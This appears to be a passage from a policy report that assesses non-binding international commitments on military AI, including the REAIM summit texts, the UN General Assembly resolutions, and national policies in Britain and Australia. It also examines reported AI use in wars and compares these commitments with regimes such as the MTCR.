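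Campaigners for a treaty made the more serious charge that the declaration would do harm. An official of Stop Killer Robots called the February draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. But the endorsing states did not act as if the declaration replaced a treaty. Austria led the working group on oversight while still pressing for binding rules on autonomous weapons, and Belgium and Ireland later backed Austria's proposal for a protocol. The US had also resisted a treaty for years before the declaration.

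## The summits on responsible military AI, 2023 to 2026

The REAIM summits continued after the United States stopped convening the states that had endorsed its own declaration. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted them in turn, so the series has never depended on one government as the US-led process did. The summits have produced three non-binding texts and, since 2024, a parallel set of talks at the UN.

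### The Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023

The series began with a motion the Dutch parliament passed in 2021, which asked the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). In 2023 the government held a conference on all military uses of AI, attended by diplomats, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its closing document, the Call to Action, does not mention autonomous weapons.

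The Call has 25 points (REAIM 2023). In the first sixteen, the supporters mostly list what they recognise, such as that military AI has benefits and that not all its risks can be foreseen. The other nine are largely requests to study the subject and exchange experience. In point 19, the supporters invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI, which is the request to governments that an outsider could most easily check.

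The Dutch foreign minister announced that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call by the end of the summit (Hoekstra 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). They included the United States and China. Courthouse News counted another twenty countries that attended but had not endorsed it, for reasons that were unclear at the time.

The Call committed the governments that endorsed it to very little. They "underline the need" to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that contribute to this, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023). A government could do that by attending the next summit, which South Korea had already agreed to organise.

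### The Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024

Ninety-six countries sent government representatives to the Seoul summit, Lee reported for Reuters in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. The Japan Times reported that 60 countries backed the closing document, while the South Korean Foreign Ministry (2024) gave the number as 61.

The twenty-point Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) is more specific about the dangers. It singles out five uses for particular attention: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also encourages states to develop effective legal review procedures. But the word "commit" appears only three times, referring to further discussions on possible measures, cooperation on capacity-building, and continued dialogue.

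China did not endorse it, chiefly because of a sentence calling for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, Just Security reported. The drafters added that the sentence was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. This addressed a concern that had helped to get a similar line removed from the US-led declaration.

China probably accepted that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, since Xi Jinping agreed to this with Joe Biden two months later. But the Seoul sentence also covers "informing" that decision, which could include the early-warning and intelligence systems that leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. A government might well want to automate parts of those systems.

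At the close of the summit, the hosts promised to focus on "translating principles into concrete actions" (South Korean Foreign Ministry (2024)). Four months later, RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the document would not improve the governance of military AI unless countries put resources into carrying it out.

### The Paris Declaration, February 2025

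The Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems was adopted on 11 February 2025, before the third REAIM summit. It was adopted at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a civilian successor to the Bletchley Park summit. Its title covers a narrower subject than the REAIM texts do, one that the expert group in Geneva was already discussing.

Bruun and colleagues record that the UN secretary-general listed it among existing initiatives in his report on military AI that June. The next REAIM document, which France endorsed, omits it from its list of developments since Seoul. The omission is weak evidence of neglect, because that list names only UN reports, resolutions and talks. The list also omits the US-led declaration, which the Blueprint had acknowledged by name.

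### The Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026

Spain postponed the third summit from September 2025 to 4 and 5 February 2026. By then the Trump administration had turned against the UN resolution on military AI. Of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, 35 endorsed the closing document at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), another Reuters report.

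| Summit | Countries attending | Endorsing states at the close | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 80 | About 60 | 75% |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 60 | 63% |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 | 41% |

The number of endorsing states rose after the summit. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) put it at 39 soon afterwards, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 by July, still about a quarter fewer than in Seoul. The list includes Pakistan, which had stayed out of the US-led declaration, but not the United States, China, Russia or Israel.

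No government that declined has published its reasons. Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, thought it difficult for governments unsure of their standing with the great powers to sign statements those powers might oppose. They also noted that the US and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

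The other explanation is that the document was more demanding. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted restrictions but did not want to be the only ones restricted. Just Security also linked the main powers' absence to the shift towards detailed measures.

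Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing from Spain's list: the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Two months before the summit, six of the other seven, all except Montenegro, co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI, which the United States opposed. This counts against the first explanation, that they stayed away to avoid annoying Washington. The resolution only arranged a meeting, whereas the A Coruña document contains instructions for defence ministries, so the level of detail looks like the better explanation for these six. The evidence isn't conclusive, since relations with Washington may have worsened in the meantime, or a ministry may have been slow to approve the text.

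It is harder to explain why China did not endorse the A Coruña document, which does not mention nuclear weapons and so omits the sentence that China had rejected in Seoul. A Chinese foreign ministry account of the summit stressed that the UN should play its "due role" and that standards should rest on broad consensus, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The same article summarises the view of Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, that China had doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the framework would entrench a Western lead. Jin's complaint about vagueness contradicts the one Afina heard, but Jin does not speak for the government, and countries can dislike the same text for opposite reasons.

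### How the wording on testing changed

Testing a system before using it comes up in all three documents, and the wording became more exact each time.

The Call to Action mentions testing once, in point 8. After a warning that adopting AI too slowly may leave a country at a military disadvantage, the supporters recognise that adopting it too early "without sufficient research, testing and assurance" may cause inadvertent harm. They then note a need to exchange lessons about reducing risk, but the point does not include a request that anyone test a system.

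Under point 10 of the Blueprint, endorsing states will discuss developing measures such as "rigorous testing and evaluation" protocols and verification, validation and accreditation. The last three terms roughly mean checking that a system meets its specification, checking that it does its intended job, and having an authority approve it for use. A state could do what point 10 requires by discussing these measures without adopting any of them.

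REAIM moved from discussion to administrative measures in its third document, the Pathways to Action. Paragraph 15 invites states to put testing requirements into their policies, doctrines and procurement processes. Where appropriate, systems should be certified against requirements proportionate to their benefits and risks. Systems should also be associated with "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated".

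Suppose an army buys software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage, and has tested it only over open desert. If the army followed paragraph 15, the purchase contract would have required the tests, and the system's records would list desert as its approved use. If a commander then wanted to use it over a town, an official could point out that nobody had validated it there. The Blueprint would give the official less to cite, because in it governments agreed only to discuss testing protocols.

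This is progress within the summit series, but the US-led declaration had already tied testing to defined uses in November 2023. The main addition in the Pathways is the link to procurement, which is useful because a ministry can refuse to pay for a system that has not passed its tests. Neither the Pathways nor the US-led declaration sets a threshold for how much testing is enough.

Some advice given at the summit also conflicted with the procurement link. According to Just Security, speakers on the opening panel recommended shortening military procurement so that armed forces could keep up with AI. Just Security objected that procurement is slow partly because ministries use it to check that equipment is safe and works. A government could endorse paragraph 15, then follow the panel's advice and leave itself less time for the tests.

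### What could be checked in the 2026 text

Most of the Pathways consists of practical recommendations, and four of them would leave some evidence if a state carried them out.

| Recommendation | Evidence that a state had followed it | Who could see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer | A named office or person | Anyone, if the ministry publishes it |
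| Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare | A written procedure and completed reviews | Usually only the government |
| Maintain audit trails across a system's life | Logs and design records | Investigators with access to the system |
| Have mechanisms for incident reporting | A procedure and a body that receives reports | Depends on where the reports go |

Designating a focal point is the easiest measure to check, though the Pathways only "encourage" states to do it. Paragraph 16 calls for legal reviews "consistent with applicable international legal obligations", which adds nothing for parties to Additional Protocol I that already carry out these reviews.

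Audit trails and incident reporting go further than anything in the Call or the Blueprint. If a targeting aid labelled a bus as an army truck and a commander approved the strike, an audit trail would show what data the software had used, what it displayed and who approved the attack. An incident report would alert people who could correct the software or warn other units. But paragraph 18 does not specify who should receive the report, so an army could keep it within the unit concerned without telling other states that use the same software.

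The Pathways set no deadline for any of this and do not require reporting. They encourage states to share "appropriate information" about their policies, oversight and legal review methods where national security allows, much as the US-led declaration does. All the recommendations are invitations to "all stakeholders, as applicable", including companies and universities as well as states. Paragraph 28 calls on future hosts to strengthen links with industry, but the text does not call on them to find out what endorsing states have done.

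Paragraph 11, which has no counterpart in the earlier texts, warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking its reliability, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as possibilities. The text offers no specific measure for that case.

### The Global Commission and the work between summits

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first summit. The commission is an independent group of experts with a two-year mandate to write guidance for governments and others. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, acts as its secretariat. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, during a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. The launch kept the process visible after Spain postponed its summit.

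The report makes separate recommendations for states, armed forces and industry, and aimed to turn the summit declarations into practical guidance. In the Pathways, states "take note" of it, which in diplomatic language implies neither approval nor rejection. Still, the report had some effect on the text. Paragraph 9, which 45 governments endorsed, follows the commission's advice in asking states to develop a "responsible by design" approach, building in responsible use from the earliest planning until a system is retired. Just Security found that the Pathways echoes many of the commission's other recommendations. HCSS (2026), the commission's own secretariat, presents this as a direct contribution to policy, and the wording, at least, supports that claim.

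UNIDIR ran regional consultations in 2025, and Kenya hosted the African meetings in 2024 and 2025. At A Coruña the institute published a summary of the consultations, including existing national policies and data on how buyers of military AI rank different kinds of assurance (UNIDIR (2026)). It also presented a framework of voluntary guidelines for companies, prepared with the UN human rights office and collaborators including Microsoft. UNIDIR was still developing the framework in October 2026.

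### The move to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN straight after the Seoul summit. Their resolution passed the First Committee by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, making military AI a separate item on its agenda and asking the secretary-general to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

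Only 31 states replied, so at least 30 of the 61 that had endorsed the Blueprint a few months earlier submitted nothing of their own. Those that replied wanted rules that were "flexible, balanced, realistic" and covered a system's whole life, including procurement. They named eleven priorities for further talks, from compliance with international law to data governance. In his June 2025 report, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He also recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risked fragmenting the work.

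The next resolution, 80/58, arranged a meeting. The First Committee approved it by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5 on 1 December 2025. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, which fits its stated preference for working through the UN.

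The resulting "informal exchanges" took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Companies, academics and campaign groups could take part as well as states. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had to provide support and write a factual summary for the First Committee. According to Klare, proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants reached no consensus on measures but largely agreed that they should hold more consultations.

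In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, according to Nguyen, in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). Support is very wide, but voting for a dialogue is easy, so these totals are weak evidence of what the same governments would accept in a document with instructions for their armed forces.

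The United States still supports some UN work on military AI. In the summer of 2026 UNIDIR set up a permanent centre on AI, peace and security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). In October the centre announced a forum on military AI, though Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, was vague about what it would do. The US and Russian governments both voted against the 2025 resolution, so their contributions suggest that they object less to research and discussion than to a process that might end in rules.

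### Whether moving to the UN counts as follow-through

The REAIM summits arguably led to more than the drone declaration, after which a few governments talked in private. The REAIM sponsors took a subject that about sixty governments had discussed at a summit to the General Assembly, which voted on it three years running. The process included a report, an open meeting and a UN office responsible for keeping the record. Going to the Assembly also addressed the complaint that earlier initiatives had left out too many states. It could lead further than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons because the Assembly, unlike those talks, does not need consensus.

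The case against starts from what the UN meetings have discussed. Bruun and colleagues found that many of the 2025 conversations on AI and security were still exploratory, and dealt with agreeing on terms and identifying concerns rather than devising measures. The June 2026 exchanges covered opportunities, challenges and possible next steps, roughly the same ground as the 2023 Call to Action. In February 2026, 35 states had already endorsed paragraphs on certification, audit trails and incident reporting. Those states were now starting again with governments that had not reached that level of detail, including some that opposed the whole exercise.

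Horowitz and Kahn also argue that UN talks, led by diplomats and often focused on restrictions, move too slowly for armed forces that want to know how to use AI safely now. They think REAIM can connect the two, and that middle powers should continue with it whether or not Washington and Beijing take part. They suggest that REAIM take over some of the help that the US-led declaration was meant to give smaller armed forces. They slightly overstate the contrast, since the June meeting was also open to industry and technical experts, but a summit held for ministers and manufacturers is more likely to attract people who buy and test weapons.

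Both sides are partly right because they are looking at different outcomes. The UN process has clearly kept the meetings going, and it has more support than anything that followed the drone declaration, but it has not produced a more detailed standard. The Pathways is still the most detailed, and the UN's larger membership may make it hard to match. When the summit text became more specific, the number of endorsing states fell by about a quarter, even though the summits did not need Russia's agreement. Supporters of the UN route can reply that a vaguer text with 170 supporters, perhaps including China, would be worth more than a precise one with 45. That depends on whether the vaguer text would later be tightened, and the Assembly has not yet begun to write one.

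The two tracks could also hinder each other. Before the A Coruña summit, a Just Security article predicted that if the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons failed to get a full negotiating mandate, there would be loud calls in the General Assembly for a treaty, and states would be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on the rest of military AI. The group failed to get that mandate in November 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the June exchanges offered a chance to bring the scattered initiatives into one UN forum, but warned that the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers would make this difficult.

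The summits' future is also unsettled. In February 2026 Geiss described REAIM as at an inflection point now that the UN processes were growing. At the Hague summit, the Dutch minister publicly thanked South Korea for taking on the next one, but after A Coruña, according to Just Security, the organisers had not announced who would host a fourth.

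## Whether endorsing states changed their policies and conduct

The summit texts and the US-led declaration call on governments to write rules for their own armed forces and then follow them. Several governments have published rules that closely resemble these texts, but many of those rules came first.

### When governments wrote their policies

The Call to Action issued in The Hague in February 2023 is a convenient dividing line because it was the first text on military AI that states endorsed one by one, and it invited them to develop national frameworks. All eight endorsing states in the table joined it, as did China, which has not joined the more detailed texts. India and Israel did not join.

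| State | Main document on military AI | Date | Compared with the Call to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Defence ministry task force report | September 2019 | Before |
| Singapore | Guiding principles for AI in defence | 2021 | Before |
| Germany | NATO's principles, which its forces follow | October 2021 | Before |
| Britain | Policy statement, with a directive in November 2024 | June 2022 | Before |
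| Netherlands | Data science and AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 | Around the start of 2023 | Too close to be a response |
| South Korea | Defence Innovation 4.0 plan | March 2023 | Too close to be a response |
| Canada | Defence AI strategy | 2024 | After |
| Australia | Policy settings for responsible use | March 2026 | After |
| China | Position paper on military uses of AI | December 2021 | Before |
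| India | Framework for evaluating trustworthy AI | October 2024 | After, without endorsing it |
| Israel | No general policy published | | |

Half of the endorsing states already had a policy or a set of principles. The Dutch and South Korean documents appeared so close to the summit that officials had almost certainly started writing them beforehand. Only Canada and Australia have a main policy that could be a response to the Call. India published its framework in the same period without endorsing anything, and a 2025 United Nations report noted that more and more states were adopting national strategies on military AI, so some of the later policies would have appeared anyway. The table also overrepresents governments with large defence ministries. A declaration may matter more to a ministry that has no existing policy, but few such ministries have published anything to compare.

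The next table shows what four documents require. Germany's entry comes from its April 2025 reply to the UN secretary-general, which appears in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025).

| Document | Declarations cited | Legal review | Testing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | None, since it came first | Of all new weapons | Regular checks of reliability | Staff must have suitable training |
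| Britain, November 2024 | None | Legal advice at the start of every AI project | Checks across the intended conditions of use | For all staff who develop or use AI |
| Germany, April 2025 | The Call, the Blueprint, the US-led declaration and the Paris Declaration | Not mentioned | Reliability is a principle, with no testing rule | Not mentioned |
| Australia, March 2026 | The Call, the Blueprint and the US-led declaration | Of all new weapons | Required, in proportion to risk | Required, in proportion to risk |

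Australia offers the best evidence of influence. In November 2021, Devitt and Copeland (2021) wrote that the country had not adopted an AI governance framework specifically for defence. Australia joined the US-led declaration two years later (Australian Government, *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military*, 2023). The Australian Department of Defence then produced a framework, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), and Cyber Daily covered it on 19 March 2026 (*ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits*, 2026). The department states in the framework that the settings "implement Australia's commitments" under the first two summit texts and the US-led declaration.

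Some of its requirements would leave records. Every AI system must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it. When a system moves from purchase into service, the outgoing officer must document its risks and limits for the next one, and an Australian auditor could ask to see that document.

The link to the declarations is less certain than the citation suggests. Australia was already reviewing its weapons, and the department traces its principles to two domestic documents, a 2019 national AI ethics framework and a 2024 policy for government departments. In August 2025, *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* described the work as "uplifting" existing controls. A ministry may also cite a declaration to make a policy it had already decided on look international. But Australian officials had no duty to mention the declarations, and British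 officials, whose government endorsed the same texts, did not mention them.

Germany told the secretary-general that it was "actively engaged in the implementation" of the US-led declaration. It gave an international example, saying that it had joined Austria in leading the working group on oversight. For the rules that its own forces follow, it cited international humanitarian law, the guidelines of a federal data ethics commission and NATO's principles.

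National policy can also influence declarations. In its reply to the secretary-general, France wanted states to repeat legal reviews when new components change a weapon's effects, to certify systems according to how critical their functions are, and to tie systems to "defined use cases". Less than a year later, the Pathways document from A Coruña called for certification and also used the phrase "defined use cases". The phrase may not have come from France, since the US-led declaration already had a measure on well-defined uses. French officials could endorse that paragraph of the Pathways document without changing French policy or conduct.

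China has not joined the US-led declaration, but it told the secretary-general that weapons should stay under human control and that countries should set up testing systems and strengthen training. These were proposals for all states rather than rules for Chinese forces, so they are poor evidence of Chinese practice. But they show that a government can use wording similar to a declaration's without endorsing it, so such wording in an endorsing state's policy is weak evidence of the declaration's influence.

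### Britain's 2022 policy and 2024 directive

Britain has published enough to trace its policy on military AI from principle towards practice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set out five ethical principles after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. Officials are to consider how AI affects people, keep humans responsible for it, understand the systems they use, reduce bias and harm, and make sure systems are reliable.

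The ministry also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person need not watch in real time, because an operator can instead set limits on the system beforehand. The ministry's example was a ship's defences, which may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

The UK Ministry of Defence's ethics advisers discussed this "subtle change of focus" the following month, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022). The phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" later appeared in the rolling text in Geneva, although British policy is only one possible source for it.

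Campaigners, including Moyes (2022) in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, thought the policy lacked detail, though Moyes credited the ministry with recognising that some weapons would be unacceptable. In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked whether officers would get guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

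Two years later, the UK Ministry of Defence gave more detail in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all military AI projects. The ministry set procedures and declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should", the verb in the US-led declaration's measures, only for recommended practice.

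Officials must give every use of AI a risk rating. Projects rated critical or severe go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, and in exceptional cases to ministers. Those rated major go to a ministry-wide committee, and the armed services and agencies can approve the rest themselves. Each service and agency must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

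The earlier example of software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage, but was trained only on desert footage, illustrates the rules on testing. Under the directive, its developers must define the conditions it is meant for and keep the images they train it on separate from those they use to verify it. They must test it across the intended conditions, including realistic hard cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them, such as in a town. Once it is in service, staff must monitor whether it is still working in the conditions they approved and halt its use if the risks become unacceptable.

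The directive nevertheless sets no numerical limit on how often such software may be wrong. Project teams set their own targets in proportion to the risk, and if they cannot meet a requirement, they may adapt it after assessing what could go wrong. In a cover note, the ministry described the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state". Part 2, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a discussion tool that the ministry's research laboratory helped to create.

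The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed the ethics panel on their efforts in May 2024, six months before the date on the published directive, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024). By October 2025 all 17 organisations on the ministry's list had named a senior officer. The ministry's first progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), still described the work as being at "a formative stage". Every organisation had reported a shortage of qualified people. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so up to eight had not, though a few were not yet using AI. In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre added a handbook for practitioners, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

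The progress report is good evidence that the policy changed what British officials do, at least in their office work. But it is the ministry's assessment of itself, and it contains almost no figures. It does not give the number of systems that went through legal review, the number that failed a test or the number of projects that reached ministers. It also excludes the wider effects of using AI, including any effect on civilians.

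Britain's endorsements probably had little to do with its principles or directive on military AI. The principles came eight months before the Hague summit, and the directive's purpose is to apply them. The directive does not mention the Call, the Blueprint or the US-led declaration, though Britain had endorsed all three by November 2024. British officials may have picked up ideas at the summits or the plenary without crediting them, but they did credit NATO's principles.

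### NATO's principles as a rival explanation

NATO adopted six principles in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. Five cover the same subjects as the Pentagon's principles (responsibility, explainability, reliability, bias and governability), and the sixth is lawfulness. Britain's principles followed in 2022, and its Ministry of Defence describes them as closely aligned with NATO's.

An ally's policy may therefore resemble the US-led declaration only because both draw on these earlier texts. Allies also have a practical reason to act on NATO's principles. Forces that fight together share data and software, and commanders may hesitate to rely on an ally's system if they do not know how it was built and tested. Under the British directive, a senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review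 Board is developing a certification standard, and the ministry has committed to using the results in its own guidance. The working groups under the US-led declaration have published nothing comparable.

Any effect of the declarations separate from NATO's influence should be easiest to see in states outside the alliance. Among those in the first table, only Australia's policy is late enough to show one. Australia cites the declarations where Britain cites NATO, so the declarations may have given Australian officials the common reference point that NATO gave British ones. But Australia is only one country, and it also works closely with the Pentagon. If NATO's principles are the better explanation, this does not count against non-binding texts in general, because those principles are not binding either.

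### AI and autonomy in recent wars

The declarations call for people to exercise judgement over attacks in war, for forces to use systems only in the ways they have tested them, and for errors to be investigated. Public evidence on whether this happens comes from governments, journalists and manufacturers, and few of their accounts have been independently checked.

The most detailed account concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected members of armed groups. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. The army had approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds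 on each name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

If the error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At twenty seconds per name, people would have spent about 206 hours reviewing the list. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. It has not published the sample check that the officers described.

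Israel endorsed neither text, so the case cannot show whether endorsement changes conduct. It does show that the wording would rule out little. Even by the officers' account, a person approved the strikes and the army had tested the system, which a government could argue was "appropriate care". The officers were describing automation bias, but the US-led declaration sets no minimum time or evidence for a human decision.

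Grantland and colleagues describe two Russian tools used in the war in Ukraine. Glaz works out coordinates from drone video, and Groza calculates ranges and firing data. Both speed up decisions that commanders still make. By 2025 Russia was also collecting large amounts of drone video, strike results and data on individual operators to improve its tactics and potentially its software. This resembles testing in combat more than testing for a defined use. In its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares warns that armed forces may use AI in complex conditions for which it is unsuited.

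Ukrainian manufacturers sell guidance units that steer a drone over the last few hundred metres after an operator has picked the target, so jamming the radio link does not stop the attack. Such drones probably fall outside the definition that states agreed in Geneva in 2026, because a person chooses the target and when to attack. In 2023, however, the Ukrainian developers of the Saker Scout drone told journalists that it had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The Saker developers had a product to sell, and the intelligence service was describing an enemy's weapon. A drone's components also do not reveal how its operators used it.

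In 2021 the UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces the year before. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not establish whether a Kargu-2 had chosen a target itself or killed anyone, and the manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator ordered it to.

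The United States has the most visible record of the endorsing states. Its forces used Maven in Iran and, according to press reports that Grantland and colleagues cite, Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former leader. Nobody has confirmed what Claude did. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon defined a specific use for this operation and tested Claude for it.

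Evidence about investigations is the scarcest. Australia's policy provides for reviews after incidents, and Britain's 2022 policy allows military accident investigators to look at accidents related to AI, but neither document gives an example of such a review or investigation. Horowitz and Kahn think that states are deploying these systems under "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any". That may be too harsh on Britain and Australia, but neither government has published enough evidence to rebut it.

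### What outsiders cannot see

Investigators can often identify the munition used in a strike and sometimes the unit that fired it. They cannot see what the software recommended, how long an officer considered the recommendation, or whether the system was working under tested conditions. The attacking force holds the logs that contain this information. Targets that officers rejected also leave no evidence outside the command post.

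Endorsing governments could release much of what is missing without describing any individual system.

| Disclosure | What it would show | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly number of legal reviews of AI systems, with refusals and conditions | Whether reviews take place and ever change a decision | How searching the reviews were |
| Test standards, including the error rates a ministry accepts | Whether "tested" means the same in different countries | Whether commanders respect the tested conditions |
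| Incident reports, by type and cause | Whether forces find and correct errors | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Number of projects halted or sent to ministers | Whether risk ratings affect decisions | Projects that staff dropped before rating them |

Review totals need to be compared with the number of AI systems under development. If a ministry reviewed four of 10 systems in 2022 and 12 of 60 in 2026, its reviews tripled but the share of systems it reviewed fell from 40 to 20 per cent. A year without refusals is also ambiguous, since the lawyers may have been lax or the designers may have consulted them early.

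Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If an army published the conditions in which its software fails to recognise a tank, an enemy would know how to hide one. Publishing yearly totals for a whole ministry carries much less risk, and Britain should already be able to compile several of them from the records its directive requires. Australia has hosted three expert workshops on legal reviews since 2023 and has contributed to a UN portal where states exchange information about them. States could also share the number of reviews and their outcomes.

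Figures collected from now on would still not show whether the declarations changed conduct, because there would be no earlier figures to compare them with. Legal offices may be able to supply earlier figures for weapons reviews, which long predate 2023. But Britain collected its first statements of AI assurance only after the 2024 directive, nearly two years after it endorsed the Call to Action.

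## Non-binding military commitments that were carried further

Some other non-binding military commitments are easier to assess than the texts on military AI, because they are older or concern things outsiders can see, such as wrecked schools and debris in orbit.

| Commitment | States, latest count | What they undertake | Who keeps it going | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | 35 | To restrict exports of missiles, large drones and their parts | The members, at yearly meetings | Refused exports, to each other in confidence |
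| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | 145 | To show restraint on ballistic missiles and be open about launches | Austria, with a rotating chair | A yearly declaration and advance notice of launches, to other members |
| Safe Schools Declaration, 2015 | About 120 | To keep armed forces out of schools and investigate attacks on them | Norway and other host states, with a coalition of aid and rights groups | Nothing in a fixed format |
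| Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, 2022 | 90 | To limit bombing and shelling in towns | The states that host its conferences | Statements at conferences |
| Pledges on anti-satellite tests, from 2022 | 38 | Not to destroy satellites in missile tests | Nobody | Nothing |

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. It is voluntary and has no secretariat. CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes its stated purpose as controlling transfers that could contribute to "delivery systems (other than manned aircraft)" for weapons of mass destruction. The exception for piloted aircraft became important once drones grew large, because the regime covers a large drone but not a fighter that can carry the same bomb.

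Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) divide the items they control into two categories. Category I includes missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres and a payload of at least 500 kilograms. Governments should treat requests to buy these with a "strong presumption of denial", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Category II covers smaller systems and many components, which governments can license case by case. The MQ-9 Reaper, the main US armed drone, exceeds both Category I thresholds.

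The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines have legal force only where members give it to them, and members have done so. In 1990 the US Congress wrote the regime's control list into law and provided for sanctions on foreign firms that sold listed missile technology. The European Union includes the list in its regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses. Licensing officials therefore apply the regime's categories as law. When a member refuses a sale, it tells the others, who are supposed to consult it before selling the same thing to the same buyer. These notices are confidential, so outsiders can't count the refusals.

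The best-known success is the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Argentina gave it up in the early 1990s and then joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. The United States had pressed hard for this, so it is difficult to separate its influence from that of the regime's guidelines. In *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry found that export controls delayed some programmes and helped to end others but did not stop the most determined governments. North Korea, which never joined the regime, sold missile technology to Iran and Pakistan.

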